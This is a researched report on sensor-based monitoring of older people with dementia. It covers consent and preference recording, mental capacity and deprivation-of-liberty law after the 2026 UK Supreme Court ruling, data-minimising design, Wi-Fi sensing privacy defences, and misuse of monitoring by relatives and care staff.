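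The pilot had no comparison group, and its participants were volunteers from an Alzheimer's research centre who were willing to have the conversation, so it provides little evidence about families in which an adult child has already ordered cameras. A larger trial, listed by Veeva, randomly assigns participants to the tool or to usual care, with a target of 240 people. It began in February 2025 and was due to finish in April 2026, according to MediFind's *Mechanistic Study of the Let's Talk Tech Dyadic Behavioral Intervention*. Participants answer the final survey three months after the first, so the trial may show whether the benefits last a few months, but not whether they last for the years that monitoring can continue.

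The written record could be useful later if relatives disagree. One care partner in the pilot said that the person she supported had three children who were not hers, and that families could become dysfunctional in that situation. In *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2025), 10 of 15 care partners wanted to share the record with family, and 30 of 32 clinicians wanted to receive their patients' records. A relative could still ignore a written record, but would find it harder to claim that nobody knew what the person wanted.

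People's preferences may change, and most want someone to check whether they have. Of the 29 people with mild Alzheimer's, 21 wanted to be asked again in case their feelings had changed, and 27 wanted to know if a technology was monitoring them. In a separate online survey of 825 adults, 67 per cent said it was very or extremely important for their main support person to check now and then whether they had changed their minds.

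The researchers in Philadelphia contacted participants about every six weeks, by phone or in person. One woman said, "You can't do this without coming back and talking with us." A care service could similarly review the sensors whenever it reviews the person's care, and after any hospital stay or major update. Preferably, someone other than the relative who reads the record should ask the questions. Repeated questions are also a burden, especially for someone who finds them confusing or tiring.

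### A visible off switch

The most popular control in the online survey was the ability to pause a technology at home when people wanted privacy. Ninety-four per cent of respondents said this was very or extremely important. Among the 29 people with mild Alzheimer's, 25 wanted it and the other four were unsure.

SPHERE gave households a tablet with a pause function. *Home health monitoring around the time of surgery* describes a study in which people having a hip or knee replacement used the tablet, which also let them check the batteries. A tablet is better than an app on a daughter's phone, but a large physical switch with a light would be easier for someone with poor sight or memory. The switch should turn off the sensors, not just hide the data from the app. Otherwise a resident might think she had paused the monitoring while the system kept recording.

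A paused system can't detect a fall, and someone may forget to turn it back on. It could restart automatically after a few hours, as long as it warned the resident first. The service and a resident at high risk might agree in advance on a shorter pause, or on a phone call when the pause ends.

The pause also has to be private. If turning off the sensors immediately alerts her son, she may get a worried call and have to explain why she wanted to be alone.

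## Who decides when a person cannot?

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, mental capacity depends on the particular decision and the time when the person needs to make it. A woman with dementia may be able to decide about a sensor in her bathroom but not about a contract with a monitoring company. She lacks capacity for a decision only if she cannot make it because of an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain.

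Capacity can change within a day. Someone with dementia may be able to follow a conversation at ten in the morning but not at five in the afternoon, and an infection can cause confusion that lasts a week. The Act requires people to take all practicable steps to help a person decide before they conclude that the person can't. A social worker who can't help someone reach a decision in the late afternoon should therefore come back in the morning, preferably with a sensor to show them.

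If a person still cannot decide, somebody else has to. A substitute decision-maker is someone with legal authority to decide for a person who lacks capacity. In England and Wales, being next of kin does not give a daughter that authority. She needs a lasting power of attorney, which her mother must have signed while she still had capacity, or an appointment by the Court of Protection. Otherwise the decision usually falls to whoever is arranging the care, such as a council, which should consult the daughter. Relatives have more power in Switzerland, where they have the right to decide for a patient who lacks capacity, according to *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (Lahr, Schulze and colleagues, 2025).

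### Three ways of deciding

Joan is a fictional woman with moderate dementia who lives alone. After she fell one night, the council and her daughter put a motion sensor in her bedroom. Joan can't remember what it is for, and most evenings she hangs a cardigan over it.

One standard is deciding in her best interests. The people deciding would ask how likely she is to fall again, how quickly anyone could reach her after an alert, how much the sensor upsets her, and whether a night light would help more. This standard is flexible, but a worried daughter or a cautious council can easily take "best" to mean "safest".

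Another standard, which lawyers call substituted judgment, is to choose what Joan would have chosen. It depends on somebody knowing her earlier statements and values. Several of the adult children Berridge and Wetle interviewed misjudged what their mothers thought about monitoring, even though their mothers could still speak for themselves. This standard can also let the preferences Joan had ten years ago override the ones she has now, when she has to sleep in the room.

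Supported decision-making comes from Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The article gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires countries to provide the support people need to use it. Since 2014, the UN committee that monitors the convention has called on countries to replace substitute decision-making with support. The committee says that if serious efforts to find out what a person wants have failed, others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their own view of her best interests.

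Someone Joan trusts would show her the sensor, explain it in a few words and try to find out what the cardigan means. She may dislike the sensor's light, think it is a camera, or object to anyone knowing when she gets up. Critics worry that a supporter can steer her, and that this approach offers little help when her preference would put her in serious danger.

These are the likely answers in three versions of her case:

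| Joan's situation | Best interests | What she would have chosen | Supported decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor's light keeps her awake | Cover the light | Cover the light | Cover the light |
| She once asked for monitoring so that she could stay at home, but now covers the sensor every night | Depends on the risk, her distress and the alternatives | Keep it | Find out why, and remove it if she still rejects it |
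| She once said she never wanted anyone tracking her, but now seems not to mind | Keep it if it really helps her | Remove it | Explain it again, and keep it if she accepts it |

### The Mental Capacity Act

English law uses the best-interests standard but borrows from the other two. Decision-makers must encourage Joan to take part and must consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. Under the Act, they must consider in particular anything relevant that she wrote down while she had capacity, so a record from a tool such as Let's Talk Tech would count. Neither that record nor the cardigan would settle the matter. Decision-makers must take a refusal seriously when the person lacks capacity, but they are not bound by it.

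Before acting, they must also consider whether something less restrictive would achieve the purpose just as well. Secure Meters' *Beanbag Care whitepaper* (2025) presents the company's motion and sleep monitoring as an example of the least restrictive approach, because nobody has to supervise the person directly all the time. The sensors are less restrictive than having a carer in the bedroom all night, but more restrictive than a rail by the bed and a phone call every morning.

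Restrictions also add up. Care England's *Deprivation of liberty* advises care providers to check whether restrictions are necessary both individually and together. If a door alarm, a bed mat and a radar were installed in a home one at a time, perhaps nobody has considered all three together.

### When care becomes a deprivation of liberty

Some care arrangements restrict a person so much that the person's best interests alone cannot justify them. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids the state to deprive anyone of liberty without a lawful procedure, and it entitles anyone detained to a speedy court decision. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that a British hospital had held an autistic man, known as HL, without these protections.

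Parliament responded with the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, which apply in hospitals and care homes. Independent assessors check whether the person lacks capacity and whether confinement is in her best interests. An authorisation lasts up to a year, and she gets a representative who can help her challenge it. In an ordinary home, only the Court of Protection can normally authorise a deprivation of liberty.

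The Mental Capacity Act doesn't define "deprivation of liberty", a term it takes from Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights requires three elements: confinement to a restricted place for a significant time, no valid consent from the person, and some state responsibility.

In 2014 the UK Supreme Court adopted a simpler test for confinement in *P v Cheshire West and Chester Council and another*. A person was confined if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. It made no difference if she was happy, if her home was pleasant or if the restrictions were for her own good. "A gilded cage is still a cage," Lady Hale wrote. She thought people in such arrangements needed regular outside scrutiny, and pointed out that nobody would independently check whether the arrangements were in their best interests if they did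 not amount to a deprivation of liberty.

*A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (Lord Sales and Lady Simler, 2026) cites an estimate that the test covered over 400,000 people across the United Kingdom.

### The ruling of 2 June 2026

That judgment, [2026] UKSC 16, overruled Cheshire West. Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to change a code of practice so that people without capacity could consent to their living arrangements by expressing their wishes and feelings. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the Supreme Court whether this would be lawful. All seven judges held that it would be, and they also rejected the 2014 test altogether.

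Continuous supervision and control still matter, but they are no longer enough. Decision-makers have to consider the type of restrictions, how long they last, how people carry them out and how they affect the person. They also have to consider the purpose of the restrictions, whether she objects, how normal her home is and how closely her situation resembles confinement in a prison cell, and no single factor is decisive.

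The judges also distinguished consent to confinement from legal capacity. A person can give valid consent if she is aware of her surroundings, has a basic understanding of her living circumstances and shows that she accepts them. Nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt about her attitude. Compliance alone may be weak evidence of consent, especially if she is taking sedatives that could suppress her objections.

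One of the three people in the 2014 case was a young woman known as MEG. She lived in a small NHS home, took tranquillisers and had occasional outbursts, and staff sometimes restrained her. In 2014 the court found that she was deprived of her liberty. But in 2026 Sales and Simler concluded that she had not been, because she was generally happy in the home, had shown no wish to leave, and lived as normally as her condition allowed.

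They also held that Article 5 does not protect someone so disabled that she can neither leave nor form the idea of leaving, because nobody is preventing her from doing anything. For Article 5 to apply to people who are in their own homes and want to be there, the restrictions would have to be more severe than elsewhere, such as a combination of restraint, medication and seclusion. However, a passage of the judgment reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* lists "electronic and other monitoring" among the measures that carers can overuse or abuse, even in a domestic setting.

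### The charities' objections

Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, which intervened in the case, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". In a joint statement quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*, they argued that it removes independent checks, advocates and automatic legal aid, and that abuse and neglect could then go unnoticed.

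They had also told the court that it is often very hard to know what someone without capacity wants. A resident who smiles at staff may be happy, or she may have learned that smiling keeps them friendly. The judges accepted that this can be difficult or impossible, but thought it wrong to ignore everyone's views because some people can't express theirs. They added that repeated assessments by professionals can be intrusive and upsetting, particularly for someone who regards the place as home.

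They replied that other laws still safeguard people. Article 8 of the Convention covers private life and the home, the Mental Capacity Act still applies, and councils should review care plans at least once a year. They thought the wish for regular checks did not justify stretching the meaning of "deprivation of liberty".

This argument about what the words mean is convincing, but it is less reassuring about what will happen to the people concerned. In *Considering ‘deprivation of liberty’ in a family home setting after AGNI*, Kitzinger (2026) describes a hearing on 30 June about a severely disabled woman in her twenties who lives in an annexe to her family's home. The Official Solicitor, who represents people without capacity in court, agreed that the new test did not cover her, but was worried that the council would then do little more than hold an annual review and respond to safeguarding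 concerns. Under the old test, the woman would also have had a representative.

The ruling will be hard to challenge. Nobody can appeal it to the European court, because it did not decide any particular person's rights and so has no "victim", as Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) explain in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland’s Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*. Two of these three barristers had represented the charities in the case, and the third had represented the Attorney General.

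Judges have already applied the new test in different ways. Bevan Brittan's *It's still a deprivation of liberty* reports that the judge in the first published judgment still gave great weight to continuous supervision and the lack of freedom to leave. Mental Health Law Online's *Re AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* reports that another judge applied the ruling but was scathing about it.

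### When sensors do the supervising

Under the old test, sensors could plausibly count as supervision. A practice guide, *Deprivation of Liberty in a domestic setting* (2021), told staff to ask whether someone was responsible for knowing at all times where the person was and what she was doing, even without watching her. A relative who used an app to check motion sensors could fit that description.

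In *W City Council v Mrs L* (2015), a judge had already considered a home with sensors. According to a summary by 39 Essex Chambers, the case concerned a 93-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who had lived in her flat for about 39 years. She could go into her fenced garden whenever she liked. If she left the property at night, door sensors would call one of her daughters so that someone could guide her home. Carers visited three times a day. The judge called the case "finely balanced" but decided that the arrangements restricted her liberty without depriving her of it. She was clearly content and had plenty of time to herself. The Supreme Court cited the case in 2026 to show why a person's attitude to her home matters.

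The closest example since the ruling is the hearing that Kitzinger observed, although it involved cameras. The young woman needed care around the clock. At night, a carer in another room watched her on an iPad through a camera above her bed. Judge Burrows suggested this was less intrusive than having carers sit in the bedroom staring at her, and the Official Solicitor agreed. The judge found, apparently reluctantly, that she was not deprived of her liberty, but said the arrangements interfered hugely with her privacy. He considered the interference necessary and proportionate, and thought there should be at least one more review.

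What the new test means for homes with motion sensors or radar is still a matter of inference. Five consequences seem likely:

- Sensors alone will rarely amount to a deprivation of liberty if the person lives in her own home and is content there. A council that might once have gone to the Court of Protection may now install them without any independent check.
- What people do after an alert will matter more than the sensor. If Joan opens the front door at night and a neighbour walks round the block with her, she has kept most of her freedom. If the alert locks the door, she has lost it.
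- Being happy at home does not mean being happy with a location record. Joan may love her flat and hate the sensor. Her contentment may take the arrangements outside Article 5, but the sensor still affects her privacy under Article 8, and someone still has to show that it is in her best interests.
- Silence about a hidden sensor proves very little. The judges were prepared to infer consent when someone understands her situation and has a realistic opportunity to object. A person who doesn't know that the white box on the ceiling is a radar has no such opportunity.
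- The location record could provide evidence of an objection. If it shows that a care-home resident goes to the locked front door at three o'clock every morning, staff can hardly claim that she has never tried to leave.

That last possibility fits the official advice on what counts as objecting. In *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*, the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) counted attempts to leave and physical rejection of care as objections. It told staff to consider how they know what a person wants, rather than whether she complies, and warned that finding out may take several visits. It also said that care providers should refer doubtful cases to the council or the court, including those where a person sometimes seems content and sometimes objects. The guidance was issued on 15 June and updated in September.

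Loomes-Quinn (2026) reports that, after the ruling, a senior judge in the Court of Protection required an itemised list of one person's restrictions, including any CCTV. It would make sense to list ambient sensors as well, since a judge who doesn't know about them can't consider their effect.

Under the new law, if Joan accepts her living arrangements, she may lose the independent check that would have come with a deprivation of liberty. She is more likely to get that check if she objects, but the court or the assessors may still decide that the arrangements should continue.

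### How much should a refusal count?

In *Ethical Considerations for Using Tracking Technology in Dementia Care*, Liougas and Grigorovich describe Robert Jenkins, a composite character based on their research. Robert is 83, has moderate dementia and lives in a care home in Canada. He walks a lot and sometimes goes to other floors, where staff have trouble finding him. His daughter agrees to a location tag, and a nurse fastens it to his wrist. At first he seems to like it, perhaps because it looks like a watch. Then he starts sliding it off, and eventually he turns away, shakes his head, clasps his hands and breathes rapidly when staff try to put it back on. They fasten it to his ankle, where he is less likely to notice it.

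The staff believe his daughter's consent settles the matter. Liougas and Grigorovich explain that Ontario's Health Care Consent Act requires a substitute decision-maker to act in the person's best interests and consider their earlier and current wishes, values and beliefs. His daughter therefore has to consider his distress, but she can't if nobody tells her about it. Care homes often obtain consent to tracking only once, as they would for a medical treatment, although a tag affects the wearer every day.

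Liougas and Grigorovich argue for "ongoing assent", which means checking regularly whether the person is comfortable and reconsidering the decision if they keep refusing. Staff would have to look for other ways to keep Robert safe, perhaps by finding out where he is trying to go. This approach seems right, particularly because the home also wanted the data to measure activities and develop software that might predict falls. Those purposes may be worthwhile, but they are poor reasons to make a frightened man wear a tag.

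Staff cannot always follow a person's refusal. If Robert had twice walked out into the snow in his pyjamas, a tag on his ankle might be better than a locked ward. But the staff would need to show that the danger was real, that the tag would help and that they had tried gentler options. They should also make the decision openly, with his daughter, instead of improvising during a shift.

Lahr and colleagues are more willing to monitor people without their consent. They recommend an unobtrusive bed-exit sensor for psychiatric inpatients with advanced dementia and a high risk of falling who cannot consent. They argue that staff can assume the sensor is in the patient's interest, much as staff assume consent to monitoring in intensive care. They would switch the sensor off if a patient with capacity refused it. For other patients, relatives would help staff work out what the person would have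 wanted.

The case for presuming that a person would want a sensor depends on how much it helps. Lahr and colleagues cite preliminary results suggesting that such systems can halve the number of falls, but acknowledge that evidence of benefit is sparse. Haines and colleagues combined 11 randomised hospital trials and found that alarms led to little or no reduction in falls. It is much easier to presume that a patient would want an intensive-care monitor, because it can warn staff that she is about to die.

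Their conditions are sensible, though. They want hospitals to store only necessary data, delete it automatically and regularly review whether each patient still needs the sensor. Under Swiss law, they say, a sensor does not itself restrict movement, but the staff's response can. When an alarm sounds, a nurse should therefore help the patient get to the toilet rather than make her go back to bed.

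Lahr and colleagues prefer unobtrusive sensors partly because they cause less stigma and disturbance. They also note that a person can take off a wearable device but can avoid an ambient one only by staying out of its range. Robert could at least show his objection by pulling at the tag. A patient under a ceiling radar can't object that way, so staff who want to know whether she objects will have to watch how she reacts when they come to her bed after an alarm.

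## How little data would be enough?

The people who install a sensor can limit what it records, even when nobody can tell whether a person objects to it. European data protection law requires data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping no more personal data than a stated purpose needs. Engineers then have to work out how little data a particular service needs to work.

Suppose a daughter wants to know each morning that her mother is up and well. One system could send her a single "yes", while another could send a map of her mother's movements to the nearest ten centimetres.

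### Five designs for one purpose

The designs below differ in what leaves the mother's home. The sensors inside it could be identical.

| What leaves the home | Services it supports | Who sees what | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm, decided inside the device | Fast help after a fall or unusual stillness | A responder sees the alarm and perhaps the room | Times of suspected emergencies |
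| One answer a day: was she moving by 10 a.m.? | A daily welfare check | Her daughter sees yes or no | Late mornings and days away |
| Minutes spent in each room, hour by hour | Noticing changes in sleep, bathroom use or time in the kitchen | A care worker sees a daily chart | Sleeping hours, regular absences, signs of illness |
| Her room in every minute | Assessing care needs, or working out what led to an incident | Care staff or relatives can follow her day | Individual bathroom visits and probably overnight guests |
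| A continuous track of her position | Measuring walking speed and balance | An analyst can replay her movements | How she walks, where she sits and who sits beside her |

An alarm and a daily answer together would cover most of what the daughter wants. If her mother falls at 10:05, just after the day's "yes" has gone out, a daily check alone won't report it for almost 24 hours. An alarm alone sends nothing on a good day or when its battery is flat, so the daughter can't tell that it has failed unless she also expects a daily message and sees that it hasn't arrived.

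Neither design can show that she is well, because she could have pneumonia and still be walking around at ten. A phone call would be a better way to find out.

The device should send its result at 10 a.m. every day, whatever the result is. If it sent a message as soon as the resident got up, someone watching the encrypted traffic could learn when she woke. The Leipzig researchers reconstructed a resident's day largely from this kind of timing.

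Even hourly totals of the time spent in each room can reveal that somebody else was in the home. One person can spend at most 60 minutes of any hour there, so a chart that shows 60 minutes in the bedroom and 40 in the kitchen for the same hour must include more than one person's time.

Suppliers may also combine several of these designs in one product. The radar that detected a fall in a Turkish nursing home sent alerts to staff, but Khanna and colleagues list a clinician dashboard as another function. A buyer who wants only the alarm should ask whether the supplier can switch off the dashboard and delete the data collected for it.

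### How much information is that?

Information theory offers a way to compare the designs. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among six equally likely rooms carries log2(6) bits, or about 2.585. If a system records which of six rooms a person is in for every minute of a day, the record can carry at most

log2(6) × 1,440 ≈ 3,700 bits.

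The same kind of calculation gives a ceiling for the other designs that send data every day.

| Design | Most information in one day |
|---|---|
| "Moving by 10 a.m.", yes or no | 1 bit |
| Whole minutes in each of six rooms, hour by hour | About 550 bits |
| One of six rooms, every minute | About 3,700 bits |
| Position ten times a second, to the nearest 10 cm square in a 50 m² flat | About 10.6 million bits |

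The figure for hourly totals assumes she is alone and at home all day. There are about 8.26 million ways to divide 60 minutes among six rooms, which comes to 23 bits an hour.

Real routines are predictable, so the true figures are lower. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any minute that she changes rooms, or about 29 moves a day, and that she is equally likely to go to any of the other five. Whether she moves carries about 0.141 bits of information a minute, and where she goes adds 0.02 × log2(5), or about 0.046. The day's record then carries about 270 bits instead of 3,700. The figure would be lower still for someone who knew she sleeps from eleven to seven. The hourly totals can't carry more than 270 bits either, because the software calculates them from the same movements.

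If she is up by ten on 29 days out of 30, the daily answer also carries less information, an average of only 0.21 bits.

These numbers help identify a system that collects thousands of times more data than it needs, but they do not measure harm. A single bit could reveal that she had an overnight guest, and she might mind that far more than a leak of a month of kitchen visits. Predictability can also make a leak more dangerous. If she goes out every Wednesday at two, each new Wednesday adds almost no information to the record, but a burglar with last month's copy would know when she is usually out.

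### What each safeguard leaves exposed

Processing data on the device is the best starting point, because a company can't lose or misuse records it never receives. Kadem and colleagues describe camera systems that analyse the video locally and never transmit it. Others use only depth images or very low resolution. But the device still captures everything it needs for its decision, so someone who takes control of it may be able to see the same data. A software update could also make the device send data it used to discard. An independent tester can partly check for this by measuring how much data the device sends. If a sensor is supposed to send one answer a day, there is no obvious reason for it to upload 50 megabytes.

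If the detailed data do leave the home, deleting them quickly, for example after seven days, limits how much a later leak can expose. However, a week of records is enough to reveal most of a regular routine, and deleting them from the main database won't remove backups or a screenshot on a relative's phone. Quick deletion can also hurt the monitored person if she later needs the records to show that a care worker never came.

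Role-based access means showing people only what their job requires. The daughter might see the daily answer, an on-call nurse the alarm, and an engineer the battery levels. Tomasin, Volpato and Centenaro (2026), in *Towards Lawful ISAC in Cellular Networks*, propose similar tiered access for future mobile networks that can sense people. Role-based access does little to stop people from misusing the access they have, and the full record is still stored on a server. Screens that look harmless can also reveal movements. For example, a page that shows the engineer when each motion sensor last reported also shows which room the resident was in most recently.

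Aggregation combines data over time or across people. A housing manager might learn that 38 of 40 residents were up by 10 a.m., without seeing any names. That protects each resident quite well, unless the manager already knows about the other 39 and can work out from the total whether the last one was up.

Taking fewer readings protects people less than might be expected, at least for Wi-Fi signals. Todt and colleagues removed a growing share of the beamforming reports from each recording and retrained their software on the rest. It still recognised people almost as well. They conclude that having devices report less often would not work as a defence against identification.

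Federated learning lets a company train software without gathering everyone's records in one place. It works like this:

1. The company sends its current model to a computer in each home.
2. Each computer trains the model on that household's data.
3. It sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers.
4. The company averages the changes and sends out an improved model.

In federated learning, an attacker can sometimes reconstruct parts of the original data from the model changes that home computers send out, so developers often add encryption or noise. The home computer also has to keep detailed records for long enough to learn from them. Federated learning doesn't limit what the finished model does. For example, a woman may not want software to look for signs of dementia in her movements, even if the company trained it carefully.

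Differential privacy deliberately adds random errors, called noise, in a way that puts a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn from the result. For example, each home's device could answer the question "Was the person moving by 10 a.m.?" truthfully with a probability of 3/4 and give the opposite answer with a probability of 1/4. Any report is then at most three times as likely under one true answer as under the other.

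A council could still get useful statistics. If 900 of 1,000 residents were up, it would expect 675 true and 25 false reports of "yes", or 700 altogether. Because it knows the error rate, it could estimate from that total that 90 per cent were up, with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. But the daughter would get a false "no" on about a quarter of the mornings when her mother was up, which is too often for a service meant to check on one person.

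Repeated reports also weaken the protection. Over 30 days, a woman who is always up by ten would produce about 22 "yes" answers, while someone who is never up by then would produce about 8. Anyone who saw the whole month's answers could easily tell the two apart.

### Hiding movements from the neighbours

None of this stops a neighbour from using beamforming feedback to tell whether anyone is home, as LeakyBeam does. Encrypting the feedback is the obvious solution, but Xiao and colleagues point out that manufacturers would have to update billions of devices, some with little computing power to spare. If a laptop sent fake reports instead, the router might aim its signal in the wrong direction.

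One proposed defence changes only the router. Normally the router sends a test signal, and each device reports how the signal arrived. With the defence, the router scrambles the test signal differently for every report, in a way that only the router can undo.

In a simplified example with a single angle, suppose the best direction is 30 degrees and the router secretly shifts its test signal by 70. The device reports −40, and the router adds 70 back to get 30. An eavesdropper sees −40 now and may see 15 a moment later, when the shift changes, although nobody has moved.

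In the full version, the router multiplies the test signal by a random matrix Q, which mixes the signals from its antennas without changing their total power. A device that would otherwise report the matrix V now reports Q†V, where Q† reverses the effect of Q. The router then multiplies the report by Q to recover V, since Q(Q†V) = V.

The defence cut LeakyBeam's accuracy from 89.7 per cent to about 51 per cent, which is close to guessing. Xiao and colleagues also simulated the defence's effect on Wi-Fi speed.

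| Signal-to-noise ratio | No beamforming | Normal beamforming | Beamforming with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.7 dB | 14 | 309 | 309 |
| 22.7 dB | 279 | 310 | 310 |
| 24.7 dB | 310 | 310 | 310 |

The defence barely affects the connection in this simulation. Switching beamforming off would also remove the feedback, and would not affect the connection when the signal is strong. The figure of 14 probably exaggerates the effect when the signal is weak, because the simulation kept the transmission settings fixed, whereas a real router would usually switch to slower, more reliable settings.

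The defence has gaps. Each report also contains the average signal quality, which the scrambling does not change, so a different attack might still detect something. An eavesdropper could also ignore the reports and measure the radio waves directly, which *An Overview on IEEE 802.11bf* (2022) treats as a separate risk. Measuring them is harder through a wall. The most important gap for a monitored person is that the router can undo the scrambling, so whoever controls the router can still use the reports to follow her.

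Noise that the router can't remove would also affect its owner. In *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback*, Seif, Kludze and colleagues (2025) replace the normal rounding of the reported angles with random rounding that satisfies differential privacy. In simulations, this caused little loss of beamforming performance. Other researchers have added noise to the test signals or disturbed them with a special reflecting surface. Todt and colleagues found only prototypes of those defences, built with specialist radio equipment, and expect them to slow the network.

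### What the Wi-Fi sensing standard does

In September 2025, IEEE, the engineering association responsible for Wi-Fi's technical rules, published an official standard for Wi-Fi sensing, IEEE 802.11bf (IEEE, 2025). It gives devices from different manufacturers a common way to request, make and share sensing measurements. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE 802.11bf Aims to Enable a New Application of WLAN Technology* lists home elderly care and assisted living among its uses. Tomasin and colleagues give the standard's range resolution as 0.5 to 2 metres, which could be enough to tell one end of a room from the other.

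The standard includes some protections. A device can decline a request to take part in sensing or propose different settings, and any agreement to take part expires after a set time. The standard defines encrypted versions of the sensing reports. The router can require devices that have not joined the network to set up encryption keys before they start a sensing session.

One setting waives the key requirement for measurements on a narrow 20 MHz channel. That exception looks unwise because LeakyBeam worked almost as well at 20 MHz as on wider channels, although it used ordinary beamforming feedback.

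The right to decline also applies to the device rather than the person. Even if a visitor's phone is set not to take part, her body will still disturb the signals between the router and the television. *IEEE 802.11bf* (2021), an early article about the project, argued that individuals should be able to avoid being tracked by the Wi-Fi devices around them. A phone setting can't give a visitor that protection on someone else's network.

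Tomasin and colleagues point out that the standard's session keys and changing device addresses protect only against unauthorised outsiders. The network's owner is responsible for any surveillance, and the standard does not specify where the owner may send the results. A care company could comply with the standard whether it kept the results in the home or uploaded them to a server abroad.

Before the standard was published, Todt and colleagues described it as having no privacy protections. That is too harsh, given its encrypted reports, but the encryption does not cover the ordinary feedback that their attack used. *Path to Diversity* (2026) notes that devices still send this feedback unencrypted.

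The IEEE 802.11 Working Group published a separate privacy amendment, 802.11bi, on 23 October 2026. It is meant to better protect information such as location, movements, contacts and activities. An older person with a ten-year-old router is unlikely to benefit until someone replaces it.

### The case for keeping more

Some doctors and developers would object that a daily "yes" throws away the most valuable information. It could confirm that a woman is up by ten every day without showing that she walks a little more slowly each month. Kadem and colleagues argue that ordinary clinical assessments give only occasional snapshots and often miss subtle changes. Continuous monitoring might catch these changes, and a record from home could give a care home a baseline for a new resident.

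Developers also have a good argument for collecting more data. Wi-Fi tracking software works poorly in homes it wasn't trained on, and data from more homes would probably help. If companies train it only on the records of people who are willing to share them, it may work less well for everyone else.

However, detecting slow change requires a long record, though not necessarily a detailed one. The Singapore researchers trained their software on 15 measures averaged by week. If each average had 100 possible values, a week's data would carry at most about 100 bits, compared with 26,000 for a minute-by-minute record of six rooms. A device in the home could calculate the averages and delete the detailed data. It could do the same with walking speed, keeping one figure a month.

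Once the records are deleted, nobody can check them for a better sign of decline that researchers discover later. A short summary can also be more sensitive than the data behind it, even when it is a single yes-or-no entry for "probable cognitive decline".

The possible loss would matter more if the Singapore study or the trials of home monitoring had shown clearer benefits. Researchers looking for better warning signs can collect detailed records from volunteers, with review by an ethics committee, instead of from every customer in case the records turn out to be useful. They would need to recruit more than the usual enthusiasts, perhaps by paying people and letting them leave the bedroom unmonitored.

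A service can also temporarily collect more data when there is a reason. If the weekly averages show that a woman has started getting up four times a night, her doctor could ask whether she would accept more detailed recording for two weeks. After that, the device would go back to sending one answer a day.

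## How can relatives and care staff misuse the system?

Collecting less data limits what outsiders can learn, but relatives and care staff often already have an account on the system and a key to the home. They could misuse the system in four main ways. Most of the evidence is about cameras, phones and tracking apps, so it applies to motion sensors and radar mainly by analogy.

| Harm | How it happens | State of the evidence |
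|---|---|---|
| Covert watching | Someone follows the person's day without her knowing | Documented with cameras; feared with room sensors |
| Control over movements, visitors and intimacy | Someone uses what he learns to question, threaten or isolate her | Documented with tracking apps and a doorbell camera; feared with room sensors |
| Restriction after an alert or risk score | Relatives or staff respond to a warning by limiting what she can do | Inspectors have found door alarms and restrictions together; that one led to the other is only suspected |
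| Replacing visits or night checks | A provider sends fewer people because sensors are running | The practice is documented; harm from it is mostly feared |

### Covert watching

A woman with a radar on her ceiling cannot tell by looking at it whether her son is checking the app every ten minutes or nobody has opened it all week. She may have agreed to an alert if she falls without realising that he can also see which room she is in.

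Some relatives see more than they want to. *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care*, an interview study of people caring for a relative with mild cognitive impairment, describes a son who put a camera in his mother's room and felt uncomfortable watching her change clothes. Radar would have spared them both this, but it could still have shown him how long she spent in the bathroom.

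Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, describes in NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline* how abusers use hidden cameras and smart assistants to control their victims. Referrals to Refuge's specialist team rose by 78 per cent between the financial years 2024/25 and 2025/26. The figure covers victims of all ages, and greater awareness may explain part of the rise.

Care staff have also abused their access to the people they look after. A former healthcare assistant in Northern Ireland received two years' probation and 100 hours of community service for ill-treating hospital patients, according to The Irish Times' *Former care worker sentenced for taking ‘degrading’ photographs of dementia patients* (2026). In Illinois, two employees of a home for people with memory problems face charges of sharing nude videos of residents, as CBS News' *Lawsuit filed, second caregiver charged with sharing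 nude videos* reports. Both cases involve images, which most room sensors can't produce, but a dishonest worker could learn from a location record when a resident is usually alone and how long it takes before anyone comes in.

### Controlling where she goes and whom she sees

Coercive control is a pattern of abusive behaviour that uses manipulation, pressure and fear to control someone in a relationship. *Support or surveillance?*, from the Australian elder abuse website Compass, warns that people can use door sensors and smart locks to control who visits, and data from motion and bed sensors to "police behaviour". It gives no actual cases.

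For example, a husband at work could see that the front door opened at 14:05 and that there was activity in two rooms until 16:00. That evening, he could ask his wife who was there. After a few such conversations, she might stop inviting her friend even though he never told her to.

The best-documented cases involve other devices. Aberystwyth University's *New guide to tackle tech abuse of older people* (2025) describes Katherine, whose partner stalked and controlled her with a mobile tracking app, a doorbell camera, a fake Facebook profile and hundreds of abusive calls and messages. PEGS, an organisation that supports parents abused by their children, found that 14 per cent of the older parents it helped had experienced digital abuse by children or grandchildren. These parents were already seeking help, so the figure cannot be applied to older parents in general.

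Police in one part of Wales recorded over 950 domestic abuse-related crimes with older victims in the year to April 2025. More than a tenth involved technology, but the examples given are phones, social media and online banking. Nobody knows how often people use home sensors to abuse older people. According to *Coercive control of older adults in filial relationships*, little is understood about how far adult children use coercive control of any kind on their parents.

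Simon Fraser University notes that abusers can exploit cognitive impairment to discredit the person they are abusing. If a woman with dementia complains that her son is tracking her, he can say she is confused, and he may have a computer record that seems to support his account.

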